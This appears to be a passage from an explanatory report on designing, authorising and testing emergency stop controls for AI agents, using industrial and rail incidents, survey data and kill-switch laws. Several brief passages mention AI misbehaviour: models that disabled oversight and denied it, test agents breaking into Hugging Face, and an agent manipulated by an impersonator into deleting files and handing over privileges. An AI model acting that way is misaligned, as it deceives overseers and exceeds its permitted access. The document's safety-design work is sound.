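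Where a person still has to press a stop button, the cue to press it should be a fact they can check in a second or two, such as "two payments to a payee nobody recognises". One named person on each shift should be responsible for pressing it. If 30 people in a chat channel all see the same odd payments, each may assume someone else is handling them. A named person who knows in advance that they have the authority to stop the agent also has one less reason to wait.

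Anthropic reported in February 2026 that as Claude Code users gain experience, they let more actions run without approving each one but also interrupt the agent more often. Those users were mostly correcting work they were following, so the finding is a poor guide to what someone would do if called out of a meeting because an agent was deleting customer records.

### Doing the wrong thing

Knight's staff tried to fix the fault once the market opened, but one of their actions spread it. Their system was turning 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the market, because the old function no longer registered when an order was complete. The system stayed connected and kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, a natural mistake because people usually suspect new code after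 a change. But those servers also still held the old function, and without the new code, incoming orders activated it there too.

When the orders stopped after about 45 minutes, Knight had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

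The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would have left the firm with whatever it had already bought, but staff could have done it without knowing the cause. Removing the code was a repair that could work only if the diagnosis was right. Staff should therefore stop the agent first and diagnose the fault afterwards.

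Diagnosis is slow even for people who train for it. In a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, NUREG/CR-1278, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated how long a control-room crew needs to diagnose an abnormal event. The table shows their standard estimates alongside the wrong payments made by the agent from the earlier example, which sends 120 a minute.

| Time since the alarm | Estimated chance that the crew has not diagnosed the fault | Wrong payments sent |
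|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Near certainty | 120 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1,200 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 2,400 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 3,600 |

These figures rest largely on expert judgement rather than counts of real emergencies, and the handbook attaches wide uncertainty to them. They also describe trained crews facing a single, clearly signalled fault, so they are not reliable failure rates for office staff dealing with an AI agent. They are useful for showing how the chance of a correct diagnosis changes over time. It is very poor in the first minute and good after half an hour, and an agent can do most of its damage in between.

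Surprise makes people worse at tasks they have practised. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that pilots must rehearse regularly. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. In 2017, Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from an expected and an unexpected stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when surprised.

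Both samples are small, and flying is not much like supervising software. But the pilots were professionals using skills they had rehearsed many times, whereas most people in charge of an agent will have stopped one in a real emergency once at most. The pilots struggled partly to recognise the situation and choose a response, so an emergency control should leave the user nothing to choose. Some coding tools have a key that cancels a task in one mode and clears a queue in another, which makes it a poor emergency stop even for someone who uses it every day. Drills help more if they sometimes come without warning.

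#### The three-position enabling switch

Robot makers have a control that allows for two opposite panic reactions. A technician who teaches a robot a new movement may have to stand inside its safety cage, within reach of the arm. The handheld control has an enabling switch with three positions:

| What the hand does | Switch position | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lets go | Released | Stops |
| Holds lightly | Middle | May move |
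| Clenches | Fully pressed | Stops |

A frightened person may drop the control or grip it as hard as they can. Letting go of a two-position hold-to-run button stops the robot, but clenching it keeps the robot moving. A three-position switch enables the robot only in the middle position, so either reaction stops it. After a clench, the robot stays disabled as the switch passes back through the middle, and the technician has to release the switch completely before starting over. The Waterfall train's pedal also had to be held in a set position, but a collapsed driver could hold it there.

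The same idea suits a person supervising an agent through a short, risky task, such as changing the settings of live equipment. The agent may act only while the person keeps giving a light, deliberate signal. The designer lists what someone might do in a fright and makes sure that none of it counts as permission. Closing the laptop, pressing Escape repeatedly, typing "no no no" and walking away should each stop the agent. Pressing Enter repeatedly should stop it too, even though Enter accepts the proposed action in many programs. A person can't hold a switch all day without tiring or taping it down, so this arrangement suits tasks that last minutes rather than a whole shift.

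### Being unable to reach the control

The person in danger is often badly placed to press a stop button. An escalator has stop buttons at the top and bottom, but a rider whose clothing is caught may not be able to turn round. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The OpenClaw user had to run to another room, and Facebook's engineers had trouble getting into their own buildings.

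Some AI systems have no stop control at all. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of them, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Many of these systems had no stop button, so the figure doesn't measure how often people fail to press one. Where somebody could in principle have stopped the system, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked clear authority to intervene, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means.

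A database of harms also tends to miss cases that someone stopped before any damage occurred, so the true share of successful stops may be higher. Even so, the result suggests that for agents, building a control should come before persuading people to use it.

A designer can test whether a control is within reach by timing the journey to it from each place where someone might notice the problem, including the time spent on doors, stairs and finding a key. In the payment example, a 90-second walk lets through another 180 wrong payments. The places to test include the duty desk, the on-call engineer's home at night, and the floor beside any machine the agent moves, none of which is close to a single control in the server room.

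### When people see no response to a stop

On 25 August 2013, passengers climbed out of a London Underground train even though its emergency stop had worked as designed. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators (RAIB), describes what happened. At around 6:35 p.m., smoke from a faulty motor entered the train as it was leaving the station. A passenger pulled an emergency alarm, and the train stopped within about five metres, with most of its carriages still beside the platform.

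| Time after the train stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| First 47 seconds | The driver asks one carriage over the intercom what is wrong; passengers shout "fire", and he hears "fight" |
| 47 seconds | The driver calls the control room, then leaves the cab to investigate |
| About 100 seconds | The first passenger climbs out between two carriages |
| About 2½ minutes | A station employee reaches the platform |
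| About 3 minutes | Another employee opens one set of doors |
| Just under 4 minutes | The driver opens all the other doors beside the platform |

Passengers pulled seven alarms in almost three minutes. The driver made no announcement to the whole train. He also kept the doors locked, because the rules required him to investigate first and because the front carriage was partly in the tunnel, where passengers could have touched a live rail. About 13 people, including at least two children, climbed over the barriers between carriages to reach the platform. The train was not on fire, and nobody reported an injury.

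RAIB concluded that fear spread because passengers saw little or no response to the alarms, could not open the doors, and could not see any staff dealing with the problem. One passenger thought the driver might have been incapacitated. Three months later, heavier smoke filled South Kensington station, and passengers reportedly stayed calm. The incidents differed in other ways, but the comparison supports the view that the lack of response frightened passengers more than the smoke did.

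The driver lacked information too. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and the report had reached one of the controllers, but nobody told the driver. He had 20 years' experience and had handled five alarms since 2009, but each involved a single handle, and he had never dealt with several alarms at once.

Passengers evacuated themselves again at Clapham Common station in May 2023. About 100 of an estimated 500 got out after an alarm stopped their train partly inside the tunnel, according to RAIB's *Report 03/2024* (2024). London Underground had used Holland Park as a training example for some years but had since dropped it from the syllabus, as the chief inspector pointed out in a statement Railway Gazette published. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* records that London Underground had reviewed the design of the driver's alarm equipment, as the investigators recommended,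 and proposed no further action.

Someone who presses an agent's stop and sees nothing change is likely to try something else. They may pull out cables, restart a server or revoke a credential that healthy agents also use, and any of these can disrupt an orderly shutdown already under way. The control should therefore respond within a second or two, even if the shutdown takes longer. That signal should come from the gateway once it has begun to refuse new actions, because a light triggered by the button alone shows only that the button moved.

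The display can then report each part separately, for example "New payments blocked. 40 already with the bank. Agent still shutting down. Duty engineer called." If the system has lost contact with a part, the display should show "unknown" for it.

The people who depend on the agent are in a similar position to the passengers. A clerk who finds that an urgent payment has not gone out may send it by another route, and the supplier gets paid twice when someone releases the held payment. Operators can write a short message in advance to tell these people that the stop was deliberate, that held payments are safe, and when to expect the next update.

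### Design rules for an agent's stop control

The evidence supports a control with six properties. For the payment agent, it might look like this:

- One action: a single press blocks new payments and starts the rest of the shutdown.
- No login: anyone at the duty desk can press it.
- No diagnosis first: it asks for a reason only after payments have stopped.
- A fixed place: the button is always at the same corner of the desk, clearly labelled.
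- Visible confirmation: a light comes on when the gateway begins to refuse payments.
- A guard: a raised collar keeps elbows and coffee cups off the button.

One press can start a script that runs every step of the shutdown sequence described earlier, which few people could carry out correctly under stress. If a step fails, the script must continue without waiting for it, because the person at the desk may not know how to get it past that step. Like an emergency stop on a machine, the button should work in every mode, including during maintenance and while a dialog box is open.

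Security teams will find the no-login rule for stop controls the hardest to accept, because passwords keep strangers out. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and sent the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Most of the harm came from the deletion and the handover, so a stop control should only be able to stop the agent. Clearing the stop, restarting the agent and changing its settings can all require a login.

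A physical button needs no login, because the door to the room already limits who can reach it. A remote stop needs some proof of identity, or anyone on the internet could use it. The on-call engineer can sign in on a dedicated phone at the start of the shift, and its home screen then shows one large stop button. This works only while the phone has power, a signal and a valid session, so it should not be the only way to stop the agent.

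A stop control that requires no diagnosis can't include some common features of incident software. Some forms enable the stop button only after the user enters a severity level and a list of affected systems, which are the answers people are least able to give in the first minute. A menu of "pause", "cancel", "kill" and "isolate" has the same flaw. Engineers can keep those options on a different screen for ordinary work.

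An emergency stop should stay where people last saw it, even though software designers tend to move buttons when they update a product. It should also be in view before anyone needs it. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled her.

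The fear of misuse was reasonable. An emergency stop halts the steps immediately and can throw riders off balance, whereas the "glide stop" Washington used for routine halts slowed them over a distance of up to 60 inches. People also set off public alarms as pranks. Greater Anglia, an English train company, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

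A guard is worth having if it prevents more harm from false stops than it adds by slowing real ones:

**false stops prevented a year × cost of each > real emergencies a year × extra seconds × harm per second**

Suppose that without a guard, staff would press the button by accident five times a year, at a cost of £500 each time, or £2,500 a year. A real emergency occurs every two years, and during it the agent sends two wrong payments a second, each costing £300. The guards below are invented examples, and each prevents all five accidents.

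| Guard | Extra time in an emergency | Extra cost per emergency | Average cost per year | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinged cover | 2 seconds | £1,200 | £600 | Yes |
| "Are you sure?" box | 5 seconds | £3,000 | £1,500 | Narrowly |
| Password | 45 seconds | £27,000 | £13,500 | No |

The table makes the last two guards look better than they are, because its times apply only if a frightened person gets through them. Someone may misread the box or forget the password, and then the delay is much longer than 45 seconds. A hinged cover also turns one action into two, which is one reason to prefer a raised collar where the collar protects the button well enough.

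The designer can also make false stops cheaper. If an accidental press only holds payments in a queue, and the duty officer can release them two minutes later, it might cost £50 instead of £500. Five accidents a year would then cost £250, and none of the three guards in the table would be worth having. Staff also have less reason to hesitate when a mistaken press does little harm.

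## Who may stop the agent and on what evidence

A button on the duty desk lets anyone in the room stop the agent, but not people elsewhere, such as a customer who sees wrong payments arriving, an engineer in another city who suspects a fault, or a regulator. An organisation has to decide in advance who else may stop the agent, and how sure they need to be.

### Five kinds of authority

| Who stops the agent | Evidence they act on | Where this suits | Main weakness |
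|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | What they can see | Stopping is safe and easy to undo | Pranks, accidents, and nobody feeling responsible |
| Trained operator | Instrument readings and written procedures | A clumsy stop can do harm | Somebody else may spot the danger first |
| Named duty officer | Logs, and reports from staff and customers | Several departments rely on the agent | May be asleep or out of signal |
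| Automatic trigger | A measurement that crosses a limit | Harm builds faster than people can react | Misses whatever nobody chose to measure |
| Outside authority | An investigation, often using the company's own data | The company can't or won't stop | Usually arrives late |

California requires its oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The state adopted these rules after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, as Perez describes. They go further than federal rules, which assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" and allow other workers only to refuse a task that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury.

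The split makes sense for a refinery, where a shutdown in the wrong order can cause an explosion. An agent that adjusts a chemical plant could have the same rule, with a deadline added. For example, if the operator has not answered a recommendation within two minutes, the agent could lose its ability to change settings while the ordinary controllers hold the last approved ones. For an agent that sends payments, new payments can safely be held for a while, so any employee should be able to order the hold.

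### The cost of a missed stop and a false one

Let p be the chance that the agent is faulty, M the harm it will do if nobody stops it, and F the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Stopping is cheaper on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives a threshold:

**stop if p is greater than F ÷ (F + M)**

Suppose the payment agent from the earlier examples may be sending two wrong payments a second, each costing £300, and staff would need ten minutes to find out whether it is.

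| Situation | Harm in ten minutes if the agent is faulty | Cost of a false stop | Stop if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | £360,000 | £500 | about 1 in 720 |
| Ordinary day, with a cap of 10 payments a minute | £30,000 | £500 | about 1 in 60 |
| Payday, when a stop delays wages | £360,000 | £50,000 | about 1 in 8 |

On an ordinary day, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault should stop the agent, because waiting would cost £3,600 on average and stopping would cost £495. On payday, the same 1% chance does not justify a stop. A low threshold for stopping is right when the harm is fast or permanent and a false stop is cheap to undo.

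Staff can also check for a fault before stopping the agent, if the check is quick. A conclusive ten-second check would let through £6,000 of wrong payments if the agent were faulty. On an ordinary day, checking first is cheaper than stopping first only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 13, or 1 in 73 for a one-minute check. Staff who think a fault is more likely than that should stop the agent first and check afterwards.

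The formula doesn't account for how false alarms affect staff. At the 1 in 720 threshold, the organisation would break even with 719 false stops for every real one, but staff would stop taking the alarms seriously long before that. The practical threshold is therefore somewhat higher, and whoever sets it should review how many stops turned out to be false.

The people who decide may also face different consequences from the ones in the table. An operator who halts the payroll by mistake will get complaints all day, while the victims of a missed stop may be strangers. Companies have a similar problem, and Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that incentives work against using a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. An employer can help by promising in writing not to punish a stop made in good faith. London's railway byelaws draw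 a similar line by fining people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

### Evidence good enough to act on

An agent may drift well beyond its task through a series of small steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a study in which a monitor that looked for such patterns caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A trigger should therefore be able to respond to totals across actions, such as the number of new payees in a day, as well as to single actions.

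The evidence should also come from records the agent cannot change. In experiments that Perez reviews, models have disabled their oversight and denied doing so when asked. For the payment agent, the bank's list of transfers is better evidence than the agent's own summary.

The evidence required for a stop can depend on how long the stop lasts. One unexplained payee might justify a ten-minute hold by any employee, while extending the hold to a full day might require the duty officer to check the bank's records. A company has to write these rules before it needs them. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system."

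### Proving who sent the stop

A remote stop needs proof of identity, and each additional person with authority to stop the agent gives an attacker another person to impersonate. But if logging in is slow, the agent makes more wrong payments before someone stops it.

According to the researchers Perez quotes, the agent that shut itself down and handed its privileges to a stranger had inferred that he was its owner mainly from his display name and tone. Perez concludes that a stop system must verify, independently of the agent, both who sent a command and whether that person may order that particular intervention.

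A gateway outside the agent can check a digital signature in milliseconds. Signing in takes a person longer, so the on-call engineer can do it at the start of the shift. The engineer's phone could then receive a signed stop order that is valid until the shift ends. Pressing the stop button would send the order to the gateway, which would verify it with a key it already holds, so the stop would work even if the identity service were down. A thief who copied the order could halt the agent for the rest of the shift but could not use the order to delete or change anything.

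People outside the organisation will have no such credential, but the organisation can give them the same right as the refinery employee to recommend a stop, by calling a published telephone number that reaches the duty officer. They can also defend their own systems, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it stopped OpenAI's test agents without knowing whose they were.

Victorian railways accepted stop signals without proof of who had sent them. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry detonators, small explosive charges that clipped to the rail to warn an approaching train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, whoever had put it there, and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a sign of danger.

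The general solution is to require less of people who stop an agent than of people who restart it. Mistakenly stopping the payment agent costs £500, while mistakenly restarting it sets a faulty agent running again. Checks before a restart also do less harm than checks before a stop, because the agent stays halted while people complete them. This approach works less well where stopping the agent is itself dangerous. An agent that handles urgent drug orders may need a gentler first step that anyone can take, such as sending every order to a clinician, with only trained staff allowed to stop the agent completely.

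### What was missing when nobody stopped a harmful system

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database is the broadest evidence on who stops AI systems in practice. It found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents, after excluding 187 others in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded the reports, recording what stopped each system or what could have.

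Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff during the event | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody had a usable stop and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classifies legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 and technology as missing in 126. "Authority" here includes the power to make an unwilling operator stop, so the category covers many systems that their operators could have switched off themselves.

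The balance reverses for agents, the systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of their 35 cases, but 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. The finding is therefore weak evidence about software that sends payments or edits files.

The method has other limits, most of which Perez acknowledges. In 80% of cases the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The split between authority and technology depends heavily on a rule that classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 authority cases. If all 331 had counted as technical, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to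 28%. The separate finding that 80% of incidents had no stop does not depend on that rule, but the database's tendency to miss successful stops still affects it.

### Stop duties in current law

Seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Several of the surveyed laws had not yet taken effect.

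| Law | Who must or may act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer may interrupt; the organisation using the system must suspend use | Reason to think the system presents a risk, for the duty to suspend |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency may request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | An investigation that finds a breach |
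| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall; state agencies may require it | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop generating the content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct a breach |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it to stop | A major security threat; refusal to correct a breach |
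| California AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The EU act's "stop button" rule, Article 14(4)(e), requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop, but no public authority may operate it. Under Article 26(5), the organisation using the system must suspend it if the organisation suspects a risk, even when it has followed the provider's instructions. The organisation judges the risk itself, and Perez points out that it may lack the information to do so.

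EU rules for trading firms are more specific. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the venues it is connected to. The firm's compliance staff must either have direct access to this "kill functionality" or be in contact at all times with people who do. The rule would be a useful model for other agents because it specifies a control, what the control must do, and who must be able to reach it.

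### American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the federal government order a shutdown. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill on 23 July (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), and it was still in committee in mid-September. It covers companies that offer others AI systems costing over $100 million each in computing power to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down.

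The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

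The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify this. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

All four triggers exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident its sponsors cite in its favor.

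California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* that it gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models. The order does not itself require a kill switch. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revives parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

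### Should governments have the power to order a stop?

One argument for giving governments the power to shut down AI systems is that a company may have strong reasons to keep a dangerous one running. Another is that governments will intervene anyway, using laws written for something else. The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5, for example, followed an export-control directive whose legal basis the government did not publish. Lieu argues in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Anthropic disputed the June directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process.

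An authority that already has the power to order a stop can act quickly. For example, China, the EU and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX between 11 and 13 March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause.

Waiting days for a stop order is still too slow for many agents. Under the American bill, the Secretary would have to consult two other officials and determine that an incident had occurred, by which time the payment agent could have sent thousands of wrong payments. The government would also have to know which company operates the system, because the order would go to that company. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and until then the government would not have known whom to order. Courts are even slower, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California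 did not sue OpenAI until 16 November over alleged cyberattacks that included the July intrusion.

A government's stop order can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second suspension with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A broad order against a popular AI model could likewise harm hospitals and businesses whose agents were working properly. The fourth trigger in the American bill makes this more likely, because an AI system can pursue an unintended goal without doing serious damage.

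These objections justify limiting the power and not relying on it for fast incidents, but it is still needed when a company refuses to act or an incident lasts for days. Perez proposes that each order identify the activity to stop, give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the government shows a fresh need. The American bill requires a proportionate response and allows an appeal, but sets no expiry date or conditions for resuming.

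## Testing the halt and confirming that it worked

Someone with the authority to stop an agent may press the button and find that it broke months ago. Unlike most faults in the agent itself, a fault in a halt channel stays hidden until somebody uses the channel. The gateway's key may have expired, an update may have switched off the hook that checks for a halt file, or the bank may have changed its emergency number. The dead batteries in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer were faults of this kind. Periodic tests, called proof tests, reveal such faults, but few organisations seem to run them on their AI systems.

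### How many organisations have tried

In its 2026 AI Pulse Poll, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. ISACA (2026) reported in March that 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. In the European part of the poll, according to ISACA, 59% did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. The payment agent in the earlier examples would send 7,200 wrong payments in an hour.

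The 56% reflects what respondents knew, and an auditor may not know a figure that an engineer at the same company knows. But ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. Even if all of that 39% worked at organisations with a tested process, about half of the respondents would still work at organisations without one.

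Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, reports on a separate ISACA survey, published in September, in which 64% of more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide said their organisations had conducted no AI-related incident exercises, while 8% said theirs conducted them regularly. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, applies a figure of 71% to organisations in general, but Hinton's breakdown shows that it comes from the 494 European respondents.

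The exercises that do take place may not include a halt. Hinton lists three scenarios that each appear in about a fifth to a quarter of these exercises: sensitive data leaking through AI systems, AI-enabled phishing or fraud, and misuse of generative AI by staff. A company could rehearse all three without stopping an agent.

### How often to test

Just after a successful test, the chance that a channel has a hidden fault is close to zero. It then climbs until the next test. The average over the whole interval is approximately:

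**average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2**

The British safety regulator HSE takes this formula from IEC 61508, the standard behind the beta factor. If a channel silently breaks once every two years on average, its failure rate is 0.5 a year, and with monthly tests the result is 0.5 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 2%. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret this quantity as the average share of time that the channel is out of action. The table uses their more exact definition to check the formula.

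| Time between tests | Formula | More exact average | Days a year with a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 0.5% | 0.5% | About 2 |
| A month | 2% | 2% | 7 or 8 |
| A year | 25% | 21% | 78 |
| Five years | 125% | 63% | 231 |

The formula is only rough for yearly tests because it adds risk at a constant rate, as if a broken channel could break again. It gives a 50% chance of a fault just before a yearly test, but the true figure is 39%. Over five years it gives 125%, which is impossible. The error is negligible for weekly or monthly tests, where the main uncertainty is the failure rate, which the owner of a new installation has to guess. If the channel fails two tests in its first year, the owner should assume two faults a year. Monthly tests would then leave about an 8% chance that the channel is broken when needed, and weekly tests would bring that back to 2%.

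HSE calculates the figure for each part of a safety system and adds the results. In a halt channel, the parts might be the button, the gateway and the block at the effect boundary. If each part fails unnoticed once every six years, the channel as a whole fails once every two years. A test that only checks whether the button's light comes on therefore leaves most of the risk untested.

Faults that a test cannot detect stay hidden for as long as the channel is in service. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* counts them separately, using the system's lifetime in place of the test interval. If monthly tests catch 90% of faults and the channel stays in service for three years, the average probability that it fails when needed is about 9%, compared with 2% if the tests caught every fault. Switching to weekly tests of the same kind would lower the average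 only to 8%, while adding a yearly drill that catches the remaining faults would lower it to about 4%. Detecting more of the faults can therefore reduce the risk more than testing more often.

The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and, according to lecture notes from the Norwegian university NTNU, that each test leaves the system as good as new. If the agent keeps running during a week-long repair, that week counts as time without a halt channel. A tester may also forget to take the gateway out of test mode, so every test should end with a check that the channel is live again.

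### Daily stops, monthly tests and yearly drills

**Using the emergency control for an ordinary stop every day also tests it.** The person on duty can end the agent's working day with the button on the desk instead of a menu. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* includes a calculation that counts real demands on a safety system as tests of it. By the same reasoning, each evening's stop would reveal any fault that had disabled the button since the last one, and it also teaches staff where the button is. An agent that works around the clock could stop for a minute in its quietest hour.

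Some agents can't stop even for that long. Oil companies have the same problem with emergency shutdown valves. Closing one on a running plant is expensive, so they often move it partway to check that it isn't stuck, and close it fully less frequently. The equivalent for an agent is to have the gateway refuse one harmless test action each day and let everything else through.

**Companies should test the whole stop procedure every month on a live but low-stakes agent.** For payments, this could be a second agent that makes payments of a few pennies between two of the company's own accounts, through the same gateway and bank connection as the real agent. The tester makes it send 120 payments a minute and waits for staff to notice and stop it. It should have a sub-agent running, payments in the queue and a supervisor program that restarts it, because an idle agent is much easier to stop.

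Staff should test each halt channel separately. If they trigger the button and the credential revocation together and the payments stop, one of the two may have done nothing. Testing them two weeks apart rather than on the same day also reduces by more than a third the chance that both have unrelated hidden faults at once.

**Organisations should run a drill every year with an important system or place unavailable.** The network could be down one year, the identity service the next, and the main office closed the year after. The organiser can simulate each by disconnecting the test agent's equipment and taking away the participants' usual phones and logins. The person at the control should be someone who could be on duty in a real emergency, such as a new employee on a late shift, and should not know that a drill is coming. Observers should not help, but they need an agreed phrase that means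 "this is real" in case an actual emergency starts during the drill.

A drill can expose dependencies missing from the list, such as the chain of Amazon services behind PlanetScale's passwords. The table shows what to record in each drill, with invented results for the payment agent.

| Measure | Daily stop | Monthly test | Yearly drill, identity service off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press, from the first wrong payment | Not applicable | 3 minutes | 11 minutes |
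| Time to last effect, from the press to the last payment | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Work left in flight when the gateway closed | None | 38 payments | 40 payments |
| Healthy systems stopped by mistake | None | None | The invoice agent |

In this drill, about 1,800 wrong payments would have gone out, about 480 of them after the employee pressed the stop button. Those 480 would have gone out because the gateway tried to check a login with the unavailable identity service before carrying out the stop. Neither of the other tests could have found that fault. The invoice agent stopped because it shared a credential with the payment agent. Most of the wrong payments would have gone out before the button was pressed, so the first thing to fix is whatever kept the employee from noticing the problem or finding the button sooner.

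A short run of passed tests is weak evidence that a stop channel is reliable. A channel that fails one test in five still has about a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly tests in a row. Daily use builds a longer record. A channel that fails 1 time in 100 has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 stops without a failure, so 300 clean stops, a little over a year of working days, are decent evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. However, this evidence applies only to calm evenings with the network up.

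### Confirming the stop from outside

The agent's dashboard is unreliable evidence that the agent has stopped, because it often gets its information from the agent's own software. If the harness crashes, the dashboard may show "stopped" while a background process keeps running. The agent's own report is no more reliable. As when deciding whether to stop the agent, staff should rely on records that it cannot change. To confirm the halt, they should check those at the effect boundary.

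| Agent | Sign that can mislead | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Sends payments | "Stopped" on the dashboard | The bank's list of transfers |
| Changes a database | The agent's process has exited | The database's own log of commits |
| Sends email | The agent's message that it has finished | The mail provider's record of sent mail |
| Runs a pump | A speed setting of zero | A flow meter on the pipe |

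Liu and colleagues built this rule into the monitor for their revocation experiments. The monitor judged the outcome by which files and database rows appeared, regardless of the gateways' replies. The researchers also compared the rule with simpler ones on eight test cases, most of them built around faults. A rule that declared success once the receivers had stored the revocation falsely reported completion in seven cases. A rule that waited for receipts from every gateway did so in five. The full check, which also required that no effect had occurred, made no false reports of completion. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so these results are not failure rates for ordinary use.

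The monitor also fixed in advance which gateways and actions it would watch, and for how long. Nobody could end the observation early, and a late receipt could not erase an effect that had already gone through. Operators under pressure need the same rules. The machines' clocks also have to agree, or a payment made before the stop button was pressed can look like one made after it. Liu and colleagues kept the clocks on their 16 machines within 10 milliseconds of each other.

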